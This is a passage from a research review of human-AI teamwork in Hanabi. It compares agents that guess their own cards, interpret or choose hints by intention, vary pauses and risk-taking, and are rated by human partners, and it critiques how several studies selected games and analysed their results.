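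With human partners, the agent guessed the identity of one of its own cards an average of 5.6 times per game, and 63% of the guesses were right. In 100 simulated games with a copy of itself, it guessed about as often (5.2 times per game), but 84% of the guesses were right.

Osawa and colleagues found in the game records that the agent's wrong guesses followed moves that its own rules would not have produced. For example, a student might give a hint to warn the agent not to discard the last copy of a card, such as a 5, or a 2 whose other copy was already in the discard pile. The card could not be played yet, but discarding it would make its stack impossible to finish. The agent's rules included no such warnings, so it took the hint to mean that the card was playable, and played it. The researchers thought that a model closer to people's real choices would fix the problem.

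Participants did not score significantly higher with the self-estimation agent than with the rule-based agent. The paper reports averages of 19.76 points with the self-estimation agent, 17.70 with the rule-based agent and 17.61 for pairs of students, but the first average covers only 17 of the 23 games, and the paper gives no average for all 23.

The researchers picked those 17 games because at least half of the cards that the agent played on a guess had fit. In these games, students rated the self-estimation agent about one point higher than the rule-based agent for being friendly, taking their actions into account, being wise and acting as they intended. The self-estimation agent's ratings did not differ significantly from those of a human partner. For the full set of games, the paper lists no significant difference in ratings between the two agents.

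The better ratings are hard to interpret because the games were chosen by how they turned out, and whether a guess succeeds depends partly on the student. A student who mostly points out playable cards behaves as the agent expects, so the agent guesses correctly, the game goes well, and the student probably enjoys it more. To allow for this, the researchers compared the 17 games with games the same students had played with the other partners. This controls for lasting differences between students but not for differences between games. An easy shuffle, for example, could improve the guesses, the score and the student's mood. The comparison also leaves out the self-estimation agent's worst games but keeps the rule-based agent's, and almost any agent would look better with its worst games removed.

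The experiment therefore can't show that the ability to guess made people like the agent more. They may have liked the games in which its guesses worked. The correlation of 0.66 between successful guesses and scores has a similar weakness, because every successful play adds a point. Comparing all the games, or randomly varying the accuracy of the guesses, would be a fairer test.

An earlier paper in Japanese, Kato and Osawa's *Increasing Agent's Impression with Estimation of Other's Viewpoint* (2018), reported the same pattern. Scores did not improve, but the agent made a better impression when the guesses were right. The paper seems to describe the same experiment, so it probably doesn't count as a replication.

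The group also tried varying how much confidence the agent needed before accepting a guess. In *Development and evaluation of the game agent to add opponent thinking time*, Saito, Kato and Osawa (2018) based this adjustment on how long a person took to move, which they treated as a sign of how well that person understood the agent's strategy. Neither the agent's scores nor its accuracy changed significantly, and people thought it seemed less used to the game and less intentional than the ordinary version. Sato and Osawa (2019), in *Development and evaluation of the game agent to change confidence of estimating*, found no significant effect on scores, accuracy or people's impressions. The adjustment changes how readily the agent acts on its partner model but not the model itself, so a confident agent would still misread a warning about a 5.

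### Pauses and risk-taking

The 2021 paper also describes tests in which the researchers varied the manner of an agent that did no guessing. In one, a rule-based agent usually moved after 3.5 seconds but waited 7.5 seconds before a random hint and 9.5 before a random discard, as a person with no good move might hesitate. Twenty students played with this agent and with one that always took the same time to move. Average scores were nearly identical, at 16.3 and 16.1. The eight students who noticed the difference in timing rated the hesitating agent as cleverer (4.9 against 3.8 on the seven-point scale) and friendlier. Of the other twelve, eight described differences between the two agents' strategies, although the strategies were the same.

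Fifteen of the students came back to compare the hesitating agent with one whose pauses were random. The researchers told them beforehand that only the timing differed. The scores were again about equal, but the students found the agent cleverer and its intentions easier to understand when it paused longer over low-priority moves. An agent can therefore seem more thoughtful without playing better, which is a reason not to treat people's impressions as a measure of theory of mind.

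In the risk test, thirty students played with a cautious agent and a bold one. The bold agent was willing to play a card with a 30% chance of fitting, but required 40% after one misplay and 60% after two. Scores were again almost equal. Only one of seven ratings differed significantly: the students found the bold agent more consistent, though one passage in the paper says the opposite. With seven ratings, the chance that at least one will pass the usual significance threshold by luck is roughly 30%. Students with a taste for risk did not prefer the bold agent, although the researchers had expected them to. More optimistic students found it somewhat more predictable.

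### Choosing hints by what a person will do

In 2017, Eger and colleagues worked mainly on the hints an agent gives, starting from a weakness in Osawa's outer-state agent. When its partner has no playable card, this agent gives a hint about a random card. The hint helps another rule-based agent, which stores the information for later, but people tend to assume that a hint has a purpose. Someone with four red cards, none of them playable, learns a lot from hearing "red" but may well conclude that one of the four should be played.

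Their Intentional agent first decides whether its partner should play each card, discard it, keep it, or discard it only if necessary. It then predicts the response to each possible hint. It predicts that a person will play a card the hint points to if, as far as they know, it could be playable, and will otherwise discard it if it could be expendable. The agent rejects any hint that would lead to an unwanted play or discard. It scores the remaining hints by giving three points for each play, two for each discard of a useless card and one for each discard of an expendable card, and chooses the hint with the highest total.

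For example, suppose no stack exists yet and the partner holds a red 1 and a red 4. The outer-state agent might name either the colour or the number of the playable card. The Intentional agent rejects "red", because the partner might play the 4. If the partner has no other 1s, "1" identifies only the red 1 and scores three points.

A second version, called Full, also interprets the hints it receives. If a person's hint points to a card that could be playable, Full treats the hint as a request to play that card. Eger and colleagues compared this addition to the step from Osawa's outer-state agent to his self-recognition agent. But Full applies a fixed rule to the cards in the hint, whereas Osawa's agent goes through every hand it could hold and works out what its partner would have done in each case. Full also does not infer why a partner discarded a card.

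They first ran 10,000 simulated games for each pair of agents, with partial scoring. "Outer" is their version of Osawa's outer-state agent.

| Pair | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outer and Outer | 12.8 |
| Outer and Intentional | 13.0 |
| Intentional and Intentional | 12.6 |
| Outer and Full | 6.9 |
| Intentional and Full | 14.6 |
| Full and Full | 17.1 |

Two Intentional agents score slightly lower than two Outer agents because each gives hints whose intent its partner must infer, but neither plays a card unless it knows the card is playable. Full adds the ability to infer that intent. When paired with Outer, however, Full treats random hints as instructions, and the score drops sharply.

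The experiment recruited 224 participants through social media, a board game website and a Reddit forum, and 148 of them said they played board or card games very often. Each played a first game with a randomly chosen agent and one of five fixed shuffles, without knowing how the agent would behave. They could then play as many more games as they liked, with a random agent each time, and together they finished 1,211 games.

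In the first games, people scored significantly higher with Intentional than with either Outer or Full, so interpreting the purpose of people's hints made Full a worse partner at first. Full's most common scores were slightly higher than Intentional's, but many of its games went badly. Over all 1,211 games, scores with Full were clearly higher than with Outer and no longer differed significantly from those with Intentional. Eger and colleagues suggested that people came to expect purposeful hints and were then misled when they played with Outer. People who thought an agent had acted with intention also tended to enjoy playing with it more and to rate its skill higher.

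### Misplays in the same experiment

Nine years later, Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed the public records of this experiment, which contain 2,040 games by 228 people. They calculated a convention gap, which is the misplay rate that literal information predicts for the cards a player chose, minus the rate at which those cards actually failed. A large positive gap means the player did better than the literal content of the hints can explain. For comparison, they analysed games between people on hanab.live, a website whose community publishes its own conventions.

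The table shows how people did with each partner. The gaps are in percentage points and come from unrounded figures.

| Partner | Predicted misplays | Actual misplays | Convention gap | Mean strict score | Games ended by third misplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 | 2.9 | 82% |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 | 7.2 | 61% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 | 12.1 | 26% |
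| Another person (hanab.live) | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 | 18.5 | 20% |

Judged by literal information alone, people took about the same risk with all three agents. But when a person played a card right after a hint, the card failed 31% of the time if the hint came from Outer and about 8% if it came from Full or Intentional. Outer's hints were the most informative in the literal sense, ruling out 39% of the remaining possibilities across a person's hand, compared with about 36% for the other two. However, people were looking for a purpose in the hints, and Outer's often had none. Outer itself misplayed only once in 2,633 plays, so its human partners lost nearly all the lives.

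Two enthusiasts made 53% of the human plays, but the contrast remained when Fukushima and colleagues left them out. The gap was also larger with Full than with Outer for 57 of the 69 people who played with both.

Full's plays show the benefits and risks of interpreting people's hints. Based on literal information alone, 32% of the cards it played should have failed, but only 15% did. Its human partners evidently meant more than the literal content of their hints, and a crude rule recovered some of that meaning. But Full still made 917 misplays in nearly 6,000 plays, more than the 686 that people made in the same games. Intentional made three misplays. Games that Full and its partner survived averaged 18.5 points, compared with 16.4 for Intentional, but under strict scoring that advantage doesn't make up for the many games Full lost. Osawa's self-recognition agent takes the same kind of risk,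 and his group measured it only with partial scoring.

These trials tested Osawa's outer-state agent, which makes no inference about its partner's reasons. No participant played with the self-recognition agent, his best, and the results may not carry over to other versions of the outer-state agent. The students in Tsukuba averaged between 15.4 and 17.7 points with Osawa's later rule-based agents under partial scoring, while Eger and colleagues' more experienced players averaged 12.1 across all three partners. The later agents followed somewhat different rules, and beginners may take hints more literally than keen gamers do, but nobody has directly tested whether either explains the difference in scores.

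### What people prefer in a partner

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports that game scores only weakly predict people's opinions of their AI partners. The team, mostly at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, had 241 people play four games with one agent and four with another. The first game of each set was for practice, and participants earned more money for higher scores. They then rated each agent on teamwork, a total drawn from questions about trust, predictability and whether the two players understood each other's intentions. The eight agents included SmartBot, a random player and several trained agents, but none of Osawa's.

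The correlation between a team's score and its teamwork rating was 0.35. Without the random player, which nearly everyone disliked, it fell to 0.20, so the score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. Some measures taken from games between computer players correlated more strongly with the ratings. The strongest was how closely one player's move was tied to the other's next move (0.33), followed by the variety of an agent's actions (0.30). An agent's average score with unrelated computer partners did not correlate significantly with people's ratings of it. Two trained agents with the highest averages on that measure got low ratings from people.

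Visible blunders seemed to matter more. Participants could press a button whenever their partner made a questionable move. Of the presses that followed a played card, 43% came after the agent played a card that the available information showed to be unplayable. Agents that more often discarded cards they should have known were playable also got lower ratings. Siu and colleagues described the effect as causal, but they compared only eight agents, which differed in many other ways.

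This could be a problem for an agent that guesses. When the self-estimation agent plays a 5 that its partner has just tried to protect, it seems to the partner to have ignored a warning, even though it based the move on an estimate of what the hint meant.

Some of the highest-rated agents came from Off-Belief Learning, the training method that starts from literal play. Siu and colleagues tested three of its levels. The ratings showed that people can prefer a trained partner to one with hand-written rules, which had been left open by an earlier study from the same group in which people preferred a rule-based agent to a trained one.
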